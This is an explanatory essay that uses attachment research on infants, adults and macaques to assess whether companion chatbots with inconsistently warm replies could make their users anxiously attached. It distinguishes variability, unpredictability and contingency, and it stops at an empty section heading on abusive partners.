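# Can companion bots with inconsistent warmth make their users anxiously attached?

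## What the question asks and the attachment theory behind it

A companion bot is a chatbot that people build or use for a lasting friendly, romantic or supportive relationship. The warmth of its replies, meaning the affection, interest and care they express, can change from one day to the next. Psychologists have long held that unpredictable care from a parent or partner tends to produce anxious attachment, a persistent fear of rejection with a strong need for reassurance. The question of whether a bot can do the same to its users needs to be made more specific before anyone can test it.

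Suppose a user tells a companion bot on Monday about a quarrel with her sister. The bot answers tenderly, asks how she slept and brings up something she mentioned the week before. On Tuesday she returns to the subject and gets two flat sentences of general advice. On Wednesday the bot is tender again, without explaining the change. By Thursday she is opening the app at work to see how it will greet her, and she has asked it twice whether it still cares.

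Her checking may mean very little. People also check on a friend who was short with them, and most have forgotten it by the weekend. An attachment researcher would want to know whether she learned something on Tuesday, about this bot or about herself, that will last beyond the week.

### The attachment system

Attachment theory concerns how people form, keep and lose emotional bonds. John Bowlby, a British psychoanalyst, developed it to explain why infants cry, cling and search frantically when a parent disappears. He proposed that natural selection had given infants an attachment system, a set of motives and behaviours that keeps a helpless child close to someone who will protect it. In the University of Illinois' online overview *Adult Attachment Theory and Research*, the psychologist R. Chris Fraley describes the system as a check on whether the attachment figure (the person the child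 turns to for protection) is nearby, accessible and attentive. If so, the child feels secure and goes off to play; otherwise, it grows anxious and looks around, calls or follows until closeness returns or it wears down.

Mikulincer and Shaver (2023), in *Attachment Theory Applied*, describe closeness as a means to a sense of safety. A good attachment figure provides that safety both by comforting a person in distress and by giving them the confidence to explore. Danger, illness and fatigue all activate the attachment system, as does any sign of disapproval or rejection from the attachment figure. A flat reply from a companion bot could therefore, in principle, cause alarm as well as fail to relieve it.

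Bowlby thought the attachment system stayed active for life, and experiments with adults fit that view. Mikulincer, Shaver and Pereg (2003), in *Attachment Theory and Affect Regulation*, report that flashing a threatening word such as "failure", too briefly for people to notice, made the names of their attachment figures come to mind more readily. It did not have this effect for the names of other people, including some they were closely involved with. Besides parents and partners, Mikulincer and Shaver list pets, groups and God as possible attachment figures for adults. Researchers still have to establish whether a bot belongs on that list. The usual criterion, which *Strong but insecure* takes from Ainsworth, is that a person seeks comfort in the relationship, whether or not they find it.

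### The Strange Situation

Mary Ainsworth, a developmental psychologist who had worked with Bowlby in London, developed the Strange Situation to observe the system at work. It is a laboratory procedure that takes about twenty minutes, typically with infants around twelve months old. *Attachment and autism spectrum conditions* lists the episodes in order. The caregiver and child enter an unfamiliar room, and the child has time to explore and play. A stranger comes in and gradually tries to interact with the child. The caregiver leaves the child with the stranger, then returns for the first reunion while the stranger goes out. The caregiver leaves again, and this time the child is alone. The stranger comes back and responds to whatever the child seems to need. Finally, the caregiver returns for the second reunion and the stranger leaves.

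Each step adds a little threat, and the reunions are the most informative part. Secure infants may protest at the separation, but when the caregiver returns they go to her, settle quickly and resume playing. Avoidant infants show little distress and turn away from the returning caregiver, often towards the toys. Resistant infants, also called ambivalent or anxious, become extremely distressed and aren't soothed by the caregiver's comfort, clinging one moment and angrily pushing away the next. Mary Main, a student of Ainsworth's, and her colleague Judith Solomon later added a disorganized category for infants who show no coherent strategy and may, for example, lie face down on the floor when the mother comes in.

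Resistant attachment, the pattern that matters for companion bots, is uncommon. Fraley's overview gives a figure of 20% of infants or fewer. Cassidy, Stern and colleagues (2024), in *Mary Main’s concept of conditional strategies*, give about 10% for Western samples, citing a meta-analysis by Madigan and colleagues, *The first 20,000 strange situation procedures* (2023). They point out that, as a result, few studies include enough resistant children to show much about them.

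Cassidy and colleagues describe a study in which avoidant infants protested less than secure ones during separation, but their heart rates showed just as much distress. A user who never asks a bot whether it cares may also be distressed without showing it.

### Working models and the two adult dimensions

Ainsworth visited the infants' homes and linked the resistant pattern to mothers who responded inconsistently. Bowlby proposed that such experience can have lasting effects because people build internal working models, which are mental representations of how an attachment figure tends to respond and of how worthy of care they themselves are. People use these models to predict what will happen if they ask for comfort. New experience can revise the models.

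People hold many of these models at once. Mikulincer and Shaver describe a study by Overall and colleagues in which people filled in attachment measures for nine relationships, three each with family members, friends and romantic partners. The answers best fit a hierarchy, with models of particular people grouped under models of each kind of relationship, and those under a general model. Someone can therefore be anxious with one partner and at ease with everyone else.

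Research on adult attachment began by sorting people into types. In 1987 the psychologists Cindy Hazan and Phillip Shaver asked people which of three short paragraphs described them, and the anxious paragraph included the line "I often worry that my partner doesn't really love me". Researchers later analyzed answers to larger sets of statements and found that they varied along two continuous dimensions. Attachment anxiety covers fear of rejection, worry about a partner's availability and a strong need for reassurance. Attachment avoidance covers discomfort with closeness and with depending on others. A standard questionnaire, the 36-item Experiences in Close Relationships inventory, measures both dimensions, and a secure person scores low on each. Making users "anxiously attached" therefore means raising their attachment anxiety. No threshold separates anxious people from the rest, and a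 high score is not a diagnosis.

### How unreliable care could produce anxiety

Mikulincer and colleagues break the process into three appraisals. A person registers a threat, judges whether an attachment figure is available and, if not, judges whether it is still worth seeking closeness. Consistency affects the third appraisal. A person who is steadily rejected learns that closeness itself hurts and suppresses the urge to seek it. Psychologists call this deactivation, and it appears as avoidance. Inconsistent rejection leaves some hope, so the person seeks closeness more intensely. This strategy, called hyperactivation, underlies attachment anxiety. On this account, a bot that was always cold should be more likely to make users withdraw or delete the app than to make them anxious.

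In the proposed explanation, inconsistent care leads to anxiety by first leaving the person unsure whether comfort will come this time. They then watch more closely, because only new signs can settle the question. Cassidy and colleagues cite a Strange Situation study in which resistant infants, after glancing at the stranger, looked to their mothers more than other infants did. Most infants looked to the mother less as the procedure went on, but resistant infants looked to her much more once the stranger engaged her. In another study, however, three-year-olds who had been resistant as infants looked away from drawings of mothers and children more than secure children did, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

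One experiment with adults, *Desperately Seeking Support*, directly varied how reliable support was. Participants under threat of electric shock pressed a button to ask for help from someone they believed was another participant in a different room. Some supporters consistently stopped the shock. Others helped on a variable schedule, stopping it only after an unpredictable number of requests. Brain recordings showed that participants paid more attention to the unreliable supporters, and a word-recognition task showed more positive associations with them, yet participants' explicit opinions of them were worse. These results support the watching link and are a reason not to rely only on users' stated opinions of a bot. None of the three measures captures a lasting expectation.

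The next step is stronger bids for attention. Infants cry harder and cling, while adults demand reassurance, complain of neglect or exaggerate their helplessness. These bids sometimes work. Main and Solomon wrote that the resistant infant's heightened display "successfully draws the attention of the parent", and each success reinforces the display. The behaviour may be rational. *A Lifespan Development Theory of Insecure Attachment and Internalizing Symptoms* suggests that these children take a "hopeful" stance that may rest on a fair estimate of how likely a parent is to respond.

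If the experience is repeated often enough, the person forms a working model in which care is available but has to be won. This step matters most because persistent checking alone could be just a habit. A variable reward schedule can keep people at a gambling machine for hours without any of them fearing that the machine will reject them. Checking becomes attachment anxiety when the person also expects to lose the other's care and doubts that they deserve it.

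Mikulincer and colleagues acknowledged in 2003 that nobody had tested their framework as a whole and that the evidence for it was largely correlational. They also thought temperament might play a part, so that an infant who reacts strongly to threats might become hyperactivated after far less exposure to unreliable care. Hyperactivation can also reinforce itself, because people who are already hyperactivated are quick to see waning interest in a partner. Some of them would presumably see it even in a steady bot, so a user's complaint that a bot is inconsistently warm is weak evidence that it is.

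### Variability, unpredictability and contingency

"Inconsistent" can describe at least three different faults in a companion bot, and attachment writers do not always separate them.

Variability is how much a bot's warmth differs from one occasion to another. A bot that is warm every weekend and brisk every weekday is highly variable, but after a few weeks its user can predict how warm it will be on a given day.

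Unpredictability is how poorly a user can predict the bot's next level of warmth from its past warmth. If the same bot had just as many tender and brisk days but in shuffled order, its warmth would vary as much as before, but the user couldn't predict which kind of day she would find when she opened the app. Uncertain availability, the first step in the chain above, is closest to unpredictability.

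Contingency is how far the bot's behaviour depends on what the user does or feels. A bot that answers news of a bereavement and news of a promotion with the same delighted message is completely consistent and predictable, but its behaviour is not contingent. It lacks responsiveness, because its replies don't fit what the user has just said or needs, however affectionate they sound. Mikulincer and colleagues include something very similar among the routes to hyperactivation, namely compulsive caregiving that is unrelated to the person's requests or need for help. They also cite a suggestion by Cassidy and Berlin that caregivers of anxious infants are unavailable when the infant wants attention and more involved when the infant is playing happily alone. Counting warm and cold moments would not reveal this problem, because it lies in their timing.

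The reverse case, a bot whose warmth varies widely but always fits the user's needs, matters just as much for anyone drafting a rule. Such a bot is tender when its user is upset and businesslike when she wants a train time, and attachment theory gives no reason to expect harm from it. Three days of the exchange described at the start cannot show which kind of bot the user has. It might alternate daily or change at random, or it might have been responding to her, if she sounded calm on Tuesday and wanted advice. Telling these apart takes a longer record that includes both her messages and the bot's replies.

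### Four readings of the claim

The claim that a bot "fosters anxious attachment" can mean at least four different things. Researchers can already measure most of the differences between these meanings, because the same inventory can score a person's attachment in general, towards one particular figure or on one occasion, as Mikulincer and Shaver note.

The mildest claim is that an inconsistent bot causes a temporary anxious state, such as unease that fades within two days. To test this, researchers would need to take short, repeated measurements of users' anxiety around changes in the bot's warmth, and continue long enough to see whether the anxiety fades. A single survey taken just after the bot turned cold would not show whether the change was temporary or lasting.

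A stronger claim is that the user develops relationship-specific attachment anxiety, meaning anxiety about this particular bot. She comes to expect its warmth to lapse, even during conversations in which it is warm throughout. To show this, researchers would need to ask users about the bot itself over a period of weeks, and compare them with users whose bot is equally warm on average but consistent. If the averages differed, researchers couldn't tell whether inconsistency or a lack of warmth caused the anxiety.

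Regulators would worry most about the claim that the anxiety spreads to the user's relationships with people in general, making her more afraid of losing her friends or partner. This is possible because working models of particular figures feed into the general one, but the spread might be slight. Fraley found correlations of only about .20 to .50 between people's attachment to a parent and to a current romantic partner, so attachment is only modestly related even across two of a person's closest relationships. Testing the claim would require measuring users' attachment anxiety in their human relationships before they started using the bot and again well afterwards. A survey showing that heavy users are more anxious with people would not be enough, because anxious people may be more likely to seek out companion bots.

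Inconsistency may also mainly affect people who were already anxious. They watch more closely and expect rejection sooner, so a day when the bot is less warm could upset them more, while most users would hardly mind. To test this, a researcher has to measure attachment anxiety before first use, then check whether the difference between users of steady and inconsistent bots is larger among those who began with high scores. The average effect across all users could be close to zero even if the effect on this group is serious.

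## Inconsistent care and anxious attachment in children

Studies of children suggest that fluctuating care tends to precede insecure attachment of some kind, but they show much less about resistant attachment in particular, and very little about cause. For decades researchers recorded how good a mother's care was on average, and few of them measured how much it varied. Textbooks nevertheless often present the origin of resistant attachment as settled. *1950s*, a chapter in an open textbook from the University of Regina, calls the pattern "the result of the caregivers' inconsistent level of response to their child". Warnings that an unreliable companion bot will make its users anxious rely on this claim.

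### The Baltimore study

The claim goes back to Ainsworth's study of middle-class families in Baltimore in the 1960s. *Individual Differences in Strange-Situational Behaviour of One-Year-Olds* (Ainsworth, Bell and Stayton, 1969) describes home visits of about four hours, repeated at least every three weeks from birth. The study included 26 mothers and their babies, and the team spent more than 70 hours in each home, according to *Sensitivity and Attachment* (De Wolff and van IJzendoorn, 1997). Some later researchers made only a single visit.

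Ainsworth's group rated each mother on sensitivity, acceptance, cooperation and accessibility. Sensitivity meant noticing the baby's signals accurately and answering them promptly and appropriately, so it was closer to responsiveness than to warmth. An affectionate mother could still score badly if she kept cuddling a baby who wanted to be put down.

In the Baltimore study, 23 of the babies went through the Strange Situation at 51 weeks, and four showed the resistant pattern. The study's evidence about the mothers of resistant infants therefore comes from those four homes.

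The 1969 report describes three kinds of mother. Some were sensitive to their babies' needs and got on smoothly with them, some consistently rejected them, and others both interfered with their babies and ignored them, without rejecting them openly. The third description is mainly about bad timing, and it comes closest to later descriptions of resistant infants' mothers. A mother who interrupts a contented baby and overlooks a crying one isn't responding to the baby's signals, even if she behaves the same way every day.

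Ten years later, Ainsworth (1979) reported in *Infant–Mother Attachment* that the mothers of secure babies had been more responsive throughout the first year, during feeding, crying, holding and face-to-face play. Other mothers had disregarded their babies' signals, or answered them late or in a grossly inappropriate way. She wrote that their babies, both avoidant and resistant, were anxious, "not knowing what to expect" of the mother. The mothers of avoidant babies differed from the others in that all of them disliked close bodily contact, and they were also angrier and more rejecting.

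So the four mothers of resistant infants were insensitive without being especially rejecting. The ratings measured each mother's overall sensitivity, but not how much it varied between visits. Calling these mothers "inconsistent" is therefore an interpretation, perhaps based on the reasoning that a mother who often fails to respond but does not push her baby away must respond some of the time. Ainsworth also observed that a mother who responded well in one context, such as feeding, tended to respond well in others, so care was fairly consistent at least across situations.

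How the team chose its categories is another reason for caution. Ainsworth and colleagues first grouped 14 infants mainly by how upset they became at separation. After an impressionistic review of how each mother and baby interacted, they decided that behaviour at reunion would be a better basis and drew up a new system. They then checked this system against the same families' behaviour at home. Some agreement between the laboratory and the home was therefore likely, and only new samples could show how much of it was real.

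Ainsworth and colleagues also called the resistant group heterogeneous and applied the loose label "maladaptive" to all of it. One subgroup clung to the mother and hit or kicked her. Infants in the other were passive, signalled to her more than they approached her, and did little to maintain contact once they had it. Only the angry, clinging infants closely resemble the adults attachment theory calls hyperactivated, who pursue a partner's attention harder the less certain they are of it.

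Babies may also contribute to the inconsistency. Ainsworth thought that the mothers' behaviour explained most of the differences in her sample, but she cited two studies suggesting that resistant infants may have been "difficult" as newborns. If rocking calms a baby one day and upsets him the next, his mother will try different things, and an observer may well describe her as inconsistent. The baby's temperament could then produce both the erratic care and the resistant attachment.

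Jude Cassidy and Lisa Berlin reviewed the research on this group in *The Insecure/Ambivalent Pattern of Attachment* (1994). They found that resistant infants made up 7 to 15 percent of most American samples. The studies pointed to mothers whose availability was low or inconsistent, and also to biological vulnerability in the infants. The difference between low and inconsistent availability matters for companion bots, because some bots may seldom be warm while others are warm at random, and a rule against one would not cover the other.

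### Average sensitivity and consistency

De Wolff and van IJzendoorn later tested Ainsworth's broader idea, that sensitive care leads to secure attachment, on a far larger sample, combining 66 studies of 4,176 mothers and infants. They left out the Baltimore study, partly because it had generated the hypothesis and partly because its associations were much stronger than those found later. Sensitivity had a correlation of .22 with security across the 30 studies that measured it, and .24 in the 16 that used Ainsworth's rating scale. The second correlation means that differences in sensitivity account for about 6 percent of the differences in security.

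The estimate has hardly changed since. *Maternal and paternal sensitivity* (Madigan, Deneault and colleagues, 2024) found a modest but reliable correlation of .25 between caregivers' sensitivity and children's attachment security, across 174 studies and 22,914 pairs of caregivers and children. The correlations for mothers and fathers, .26 and .21, were statistically equivalent.

Madigan and colleagues also found that maternal sensitivity correlated at −.24 with avoidant attachment, −.19 with disorganized attachment and −.12 with resistant attachment. Resistant attachment, the pattern that people worry about most in connection with bots, had the weakest correlation, which corresponds to between 1 and 2 percent of the variation. The differences between the three correlations may be due to chance. Simply Psychology's *Maternal Sensitivity & Child Attachment Security*, a summary of the meta-analysis,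 reports that they were not significant and that the analysis may have lacked the statistical power to separate the patterns. Rare categories also tend to produce small correlations.

Neither meta-analysis can show whether consistency matters. When a study had observed mothers several times, De Wolff and van IJzendoorn combined the results into one. For example, when one researcher had measured sensitivity at one, four and nine months, they averaged the three associations with attachment. They also pooled the avoidant and resistant infants, because only some of the studies reported them separately.

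Suppose observers visit two mothers six times each and rate their care from 1 to 9. One mother scores 5 on every visit, and the other alternates between 9 and 1. Both average 5, so an analysis of averages can't distinguish them, even though attachment theory predicts that their children will be quite different. The standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary, is 0 for the first mother and about 4 for the second.

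The midpoint of Ainsworth's sensitivity scale is labeled "inconsistently sensitive", so coders are supposed to put a mother who swings between attentive and oblivious in the middle, above one who is steadily insensitive. If resistant infants typically had inconsistent mothers, resistant attachment would correlate only weakly with sensitivity, as Madigan and colleagues found (−.12). The weak correlation is therefore compatible with the inconsistency hypothesis, but it doesn't support it, because the rarity of resistant infants would have much the same effect.

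The earlier meta-analysis is more helpful on what kind of care matters. De Wolff and van IJzendoorn had experts who didn't know the results sort the measures of mothering into groups. How promptly or how often a mother responded, regardless of whether the response was appropriate, correlated with security at only .10, significantly less than sensitivity did. A positive attitude towards the baby, which included measures of warmth and delight, correlated at .18. The highest correlation, .32, came from just three studies of mutuality, meaning exchanges in which mother and baby attend to the same thing and she adjusts to his level of arousal. A companion bot answers within seconds at any hour, but if adults resemble infants in this respect, that speed will do less for a user's security than appropriate answers will.

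Madigan and colleagues also found stronger associations between maternal sensitivity and attachment when researchers had watched the mother for longer. A mother's behavior during a brief visit may not be typical of her, and a companion bot's behavior during one afternoon's conversation may not be typical either.

### A direct test of fluctuating care

A few researchers have measured variation in care itself. *The predictive significance of fluctuations in early maternal sensitivity* (Eller, Magro and colleagues, 2022) describes several earlier studies. Lindhiem and colleagues filmed mothers with their children ten times and found that many were consistent, but those with less coherent working models varied more. Manning found that toddlers whose mothers' sensitivity varied more across several observations were more often insecure in the Strange Situation. Chen and colleagues compared free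 play with stressful tasks and found that toddlers whose mothers' sensitivity changed more between the two had poorer attention, engaged less positively and showed more negative emotion. Manning's result is the closest to the textbook claim, although it concerns insecurity in general rather than anxious attachment specifically.

Eller's team extended the question to adulthood, using data from the Minnesota Longitudinal Study of Risk and Adaptation. In 1975 and 1976, the study recruited 267 women in Minneapolis who were living below the poverty line and expecting their first child. Researchers followed the children for more than 30 years, and 146 had complete data for this analysis. The team registered its hypotheses and analysis method in advance.

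Observers had coded each mother's sensitivity seven times, when the child was 3, 6, 24, 30, 42 and 72 months old and again at 13 years. Mothers fed their babies at 3 months, and fed and played with them at 6 months. At 24 and 42 months and at 13 years, the child attempted a problem that was deliberately too hard, and the observers rated how well the mother supported the child. The assessments at 30 and 72 months combined observation at home with an interview. Eller and colleagues converted all the scores to a common scale, then used each mother's average as her level of sensitivity and the standard deviation of her scores as her fluctuation.

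The first outcome was secure base script knowledge. People with a secure base script expect that when they are in trouble, they will signal distress, someone will notice and help, the help will work, and they will go back to what they were doing. Coders scored this knowledge from 1 to 9 using interviews at ages 19 and 26 in which participants recalled their early relationships with caregivers. The second outcome was relationship effectiveness at age 32. Coders used transcripts of interviews about participants' romantic histories to rate trust, care, sensitivity to each other's needs and recovery from conflict from 1 to 5.

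Average sensitivity and fluctuation in sensitivity correlated about equally strongly with script knowledge (.36 and −.37), and each made its own contribution when the researchers entered the two together. Only fluctuation correlated significantly with relationship effectiveness (−.20, compared with .08 for average sensitivity). The researchers fitted a statistical model in which steadier and more sensitive care led to a clearer script, which in turn led to better relationships. The results held after controlling for the mother's depressive symptoms, stressful events in the family, education and social position. The median relationship rating was 5, the top of the scale, for people whose mothers had been consistent, and 3 for those whose mothers' sensitivity had fluctuated a lot.

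This is the best evidence in humans that the consistency of care matters separately from its quality. In the Minnesota sample, less sensitive mothers were also somewhat less consistent (sensitivity and inconsistency correlated at −.27).

However, neither outcome measured attachment anxiety specifically. A low script score means that someone lacks a clear expectation of effective help. Both an avoidant person who expects nothing from others and an anxious person who expects help to come and go could score low. The relationship rating does not separate avoidant from anxious people either. Eller and colleagues note that their reasoning agrees with the theory that unpredictable care produces anxious attachment, but they tested a broader kind of insecurity.

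A standard deviation is also a crude measure of unpredictability. A mother who was depressed in the first year and improved steadily until her child was 13 would have a large standard deviation, as would a mother whose care repeatedly improved and worsened, but only the second would be unpredictable to her child. Seven observations over 13 years cannot show whether care changed from day to day, which is the timescale on which a companion bot's user would notice changes. The researchers acknowledge that some of the fluctuation may come from the different tasks. Coding errors would add to it. The sample was too small to test whether fluctuation does more harm when average care is poor, and all the families had started out in poverty. The study also does not control for the genes that mothers and children share.

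### Unpredictable signals from one moment to the next

Another group of researchers studies care on a timescale of seconds. They film a mother playing with her baby, record each sight, sound and touch she provides, and calculate an entropy rate, which is higher when her next signal is harder to predict from the current one. According to *Unpredictable maternal sensory signals in caregiving behavior are associated with child effortful control*, patterns of sensory input shape developing brain circuits, as is well documented for vision and hearing, so unpredictable signals from a mother might disturb the circuits that handle thought and emotion.

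Of the research on children, *The Connection and Development of Unpredictability and Sensitivity in Maternal Care* comes closest to studying unpredictability in the strict sense. A mother can talk, smile and touch as much as any other, but in an order her baby cannot anticipate. The paper treats the unpredictability of a mother's signals and her sensitivity as two distinct aspects of care, and follows both from infancy to toddlerhood.

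Elysia Poggi Davis and colleagues reported the first major result in 2017, in *Exposure to Unpredictable Maternal Sensory Signals Influences Cognitive Development Across Species*. They studied 128 mothers and infants. Children whose mothers had given less predictable signals did worse on a test of mental development at age two and on a memory task at six and a half. They also studied 12 rat mothers and 28 of their adolescent offspring. The offspring that had received less predictable care had poorer spatial memory.

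Rat studies are useful because researchers can change the care that pups receive. The standard method is to give some mothers too little nesting material. These mothers tend to provide roughly as much care overall as other mothers, but in short, disordered bouts. This comes close to changing only the predictability of care, though a shortage of bedding is itself stressful and may affect the pups in other ways.

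Davis and colleagues studied this in 2019 in two groups of families, 135 in Turku, Finland, and 192 in Irvine, California. In both groups, infants who had received less predictable signals had poorer effortful control, the ability to hold back an impulse and direct attention, at age one. The association lasted until the end of each follow-up, at age two in Turku and nine and a half in Irvine. The groups differed in ethnicity and income, so the association is unlikely to be specific to one population.

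Davis, McCormack and colleagues extended the work to three species in *Early life exposure to unpredictable parental sensory signals shapes cognitive development* (2022). *Unpredictable maternal signals and developmental profiles of child executive function* (January 2026) covers executive function, the group of skills that includes working memory, attention and inhibition.

Almost all of these outcomes are cognitive. Researchers in this field have also studied internalizing behaviour, such as fearfulness, withdrawal and low mood, which is closer to anxious attachment. But a fearful child is not necessarily anxious about whether her mother will respond, and a child who does have that anxiety can still remember lists of words well. None of these results shows that unpredictable signals make children resistant. The studies are more useful to a bot researcher for showing that observers can measure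 unpredictability separately from the quality of care, and that unpredictability measured this way predicts some outcomes.

### Too much contingency and too little

In *The Origins of 12-Month Attachment* (2010), Beatrice Beebe and colleagues found evidence against the idea that a caregiver should respond as reliably and as closely as possible. They filmed 84 mothers and their infants playing face to face at four months, coded attention, emotion, touch and posture second by second, and observed the same infants in the Strange Situation at 12 months.

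The team measured interactive contingency, which is how far each partner's behaviour followed from what the other had just done, and self-contingency, which is how far it followed from that person's own behaviour a moment earlier. A mother with low self-contingency was hard to predict from one second to the next. Pairs whose infants later proved insecure had higher values than secure pairs in some cases and lower values in others, depending on which partner and which behaviour the team examined. A mother who tracks every change in her baby's face may be over-vigilant, leaving the baby no chance to settle by himself.

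Beebe's study is unusual in having enough resistant infants to analyze separately (the avoidant ones were too few). At four months, the resistant infants and their mothers differed from other pairs in having trouble with touch and personal space, with one partner approaching as the other withdrew. Later attachment was related in fewer ways to the mother's coordination with her baby than to the baby's coordination with her or to either partner's stability from moment to moment. The study made many comparisons in a modest sample, and other researchers would need to repeat them before anyone relied on the details. But the results make it hard to defend the view that more contingency is always better.

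Edward Tronick's research also suggests that care doesn't have to be perfectly consistent. When he and his colleagues coded ordinary play between mothers and babies, they found that the pair's emotional states matched only about 30 percent of the time or less. The baby might look away as the mother leans in, or start to fuss as she smiles. Usually one of them adjusts within seconds and their states match again. Tronick calls this repair and argues that babies learn from it that a bad moment will pass and that they can do something to end it.

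Edward Tronick's still-face experiments show how babies react when their mothers stop responding. A mother plays normally with her baby, then looks at the baby for a couple of minutes without responding or changing her expression. Most babies smile, babble and reach to win her back, and become upset or turn away when nothing works. Tronick and Andrew Gianino found that babies who more often got back in step with their mothers after a mismatch in ordinary play were more likely to keep trying to re-engage them during the experiment.

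This suggests that a companion bot's occasional flat reply matters less than what the bot does next. If a user writes that the bot seems distant, and it notices and adjusts, it has repaired the mismatch. If it denies that anything has changed, or stays flat until its warmth returns for no apparent reason the next day, the user learns that the warmth comes back but not that she can help bring it back.

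### Macaque mothers with an unreliable food supply

Ethics committees would not let researchers assign babies to inconsistent mothers. The nearest substitute is a series of experiments on bonnet macaques that Leonard Rosenblum and Gayle Paully began with *The Effects of Varying Environmental Demands on Maternal and Infant Behavior* (1984). They varied how hard the mothers had to work for food. One group could always find it easily, another always had to search for hours, and a third had variable foraging demand, with easy and hard periods alternating every two weeks.

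The infants in the variable group clung to their mothers most and played and explored least, and the adults in their group groomed one another less and fought more over rank. In 1996 Jeremy Coplan and colleagues reported that monkeys raised under variable demand had higher levels of corticotropin-releasing factor, a stress-related brain chemical, as adults than monkeys whose mothers' foraging had always been easy or always been hard.

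Mothers in the variable group had easy access to food half the time, so their lives were less demanding on average than those of mothers in the consistently hard group. If only the difficulty of finding food mattered, the variable group's infants should have fared better than the hard group's and worse than the easy group's. They fared worst, so something about the alternation harmed them.

It is unclear exactly what about the variable condition affected the infants. The experimenters varied the mothers' work but did not control their affection, and fighting among the adults could have frightened the infants whatever their own mothers did. The groups were also small. Because the conditions changed on a fixed two-week cycle, the experiment tested variability more than unpredictability, unless macaques cannot learn a cycle that long. The infants' clinging and limited exploration resemble resistant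 attachment but are not enough to diagnose it. Even so, this is experimental evidence that an unstable situation can be worse for an infant than a consistently hard one, and there is no equivalent evidence from research on human children.

### From infants to adults who can close the app

The findings about how babies learn what to expect are the part of this research most likely to apply to adults. Ainsworth, Blehar and colleagues explain in *Patterns of Attachment* that a baby who has come to doubt his mother's accessibility will stay closer to her than one who takes it for granted. Towards the end of the first year, he begins to anticipate what she will do, to the extent that she is reasonably consistent, and to adjust his own plans accordingly. This learning doesn't require an infant's brain, so a woman who opens an app at work to see how her bot will greet her may be doing something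 similar.

Much of what researchers observed in infants has no counterpart in a text conversation, though. Ainsworth found that picking up a crying baby was the most common and most effective response, and that attachment depended more on how a mother held her baby than on how long. In Beebe's study, touch and physical distance distinguished the mother-infant pairs in which the infant was later classified as resistant. A companion bot cannot touch or hold its user, so the most specific precursors of resistant attachment don't apply to it. That leaves the more general findings about timing and predictability.

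Adults can also leave, unlike a baby, who cannot choose another mother and has almost no way except protest to change how his own behaves. A user who finds a bot unreliable can delete it, ring a friend or try a competitor, and many presumably do, which should limit the harm to most people. A survey of current users would miss everyone who left. Those who stay with an inconsistent bot are not a random sample of those who started, and they may include the people who feel they have nowhere else to go.

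Eller and colleagues suggest that several consistent caregivers could shield a child from the effects of a mother whose care fluctuates. A steady partner and close friends may protect a bot's user in a similar way, but a user whose only confidant is the bot lacks that protection. Isolated users are the adult users whose position is most like an infant's, so a study that leaves out users' other relationships could overlook the people at greatest risk.

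Adults can also understand reasons. Ainsworth and colleagues describe a one-year-old as too egocentric to work out what his mother is planning. Children begin to see things from her point of view only at about three or later. Older children and adults can bear long absences without much distress if they have agreed to them and know why they are happening, and calls and letters help. A user who has read that the company changed its model can attribute the bot's sudden coldness to that change rather than to being unlovable. This could matter a great deal, because attachment anxiety includes doubts about one's own worth as well as about the partner. An announced change should therefore do less harm than an unexplained one of the same size, though nobody has shown this with bots. Explanations also have limits. Ainsworth and colleagues add that when a loss is inexplicable or permanent, the inner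 image of an attachment figure gives little comfort, even to a mature adult.

Timing may be the biggest difference between a baby with an inconsistent caregiver and an adult with an inconsistent bot. A baby forms his first working models from his first relationships, and he spends most of his waking hours in them. According to *Unpredictable maternal signals and developmental profiles of child executive function*, brain circuits are especially responsive to particular kinds of experience during sensitive periods early in life. That argument gives no reason to expect the same effect in a 35-year-old, who has decades of experience with other people and talks to the bot for an hour in the evening. Ainsworth did not think the first year fixed attachment permanently, so change remains possible. But if an inconsistent bot affects an adult, the most likely result is anxiety about that bot, and any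 spread to her other relationships would probably be slower and weaker.

In one respect, the effects of inconsistent warmth are easier to study in adults who use companion bots than in children. In families, a difficult baby may have made his mother inconsistent, or the two may have inherited the same temperament. Researchers can rule out both explanations by randomly assigning users to a consistently or inconsistently warm bot.

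## Intermittent affection between adults

A partner who is affectionate one week and distant the next may make someone anxious about losing them. The inconsistency may also increase the person's attraction, keep them seeking affection long after it has stopped, or drive them away. These outcomes can look alike from outside. For example, a user who opens a companion bot forty times a day may be afraid of losing it, infatuated with it or just in the habit of using it, and the company's usage figures would not distinguish between these.

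### Why occasional rewards keep people trying

In the psychology of learning, a "schedule" is the rule that determines which actions earn a reward. A continuous schedule rewards every action. A variable-ratio schedule gives a reward after an unpredictable number of actions, as a slot machine does, so acting more often brings more rewards. A variable-interval schedule rewards the first action after an unpredictable length of time, so acting constantly brings each reward sooner but adds few rewards overall. A companion bot could resemble either variable schedule. If it sometimes responds warmly when its user pleads, more pleading will bring more warmth. If its warmth depends on which version of the model is running that day, pleading has no effect, and the user can only check whether the warmth has returned.

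After a reward stops for good, animals and people keep trying for it longer if they used to get it only sometimes than if they got it every time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect. *He Loves Me; He Loves Me Not* (Henderson, 1994), a thesis on women who had left abusive partners, describes it as one possible reason why women return to men who alternate between violence and affection.

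To see how the effect can arise, suppose four bots permanently stop giving warm greetings on the same day. Each user gives up after a run of cold greetings that would have had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring under her bot's old pattern.

| Old pattern | Cold greetings before she gives up | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Always warm | 1 | She has never had a cold greeting before |
| Warm half the time, at random | 5 | Five in a row had a 3% chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) |
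| Warm a quarter of the time, at random | 11 | Eleven in a row had a 4% chance (0.75 multiplied by itself eleven times) |
| Warm every fourth time, in strict order | 4 | She has never had more than three in a row |

The user who persists longest is one of the two who received the least warmth. The last two bots were equally warm on average and equally variable, so the gap between 11 and 4 comes entirely from unpredictability. Real users also take longer to notice that warmth has ended if it was always patchy, though they don't calculate like this.

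The psychologist Abram Amsel offered another explanation in the 1950s. Missing an expected reward is frustrating, and a learner who often gets the reward soon after a disappointment learns to treat frustration as a cue to keep trying. On Amsel's account, users could learn some persistence even from the bot with the strict four-greeting cycle, because each warm greeting follows three disappointments.

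Neither explanation involves fear of rejection, so persistence alone doesn't show attachment anxiety. The user who tries eleven times may just be slow to conclude that the bot has changed. A lack of persistence doesn't rule anxiety out either, since someone who finds the uncertainty painful may delete the app after two days. The extinction effect also occurs after the rewards have ended, whereas most of the worry about inconsistent bots is about the period when warmth is still coming and going.

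### Attachment to abusive partners

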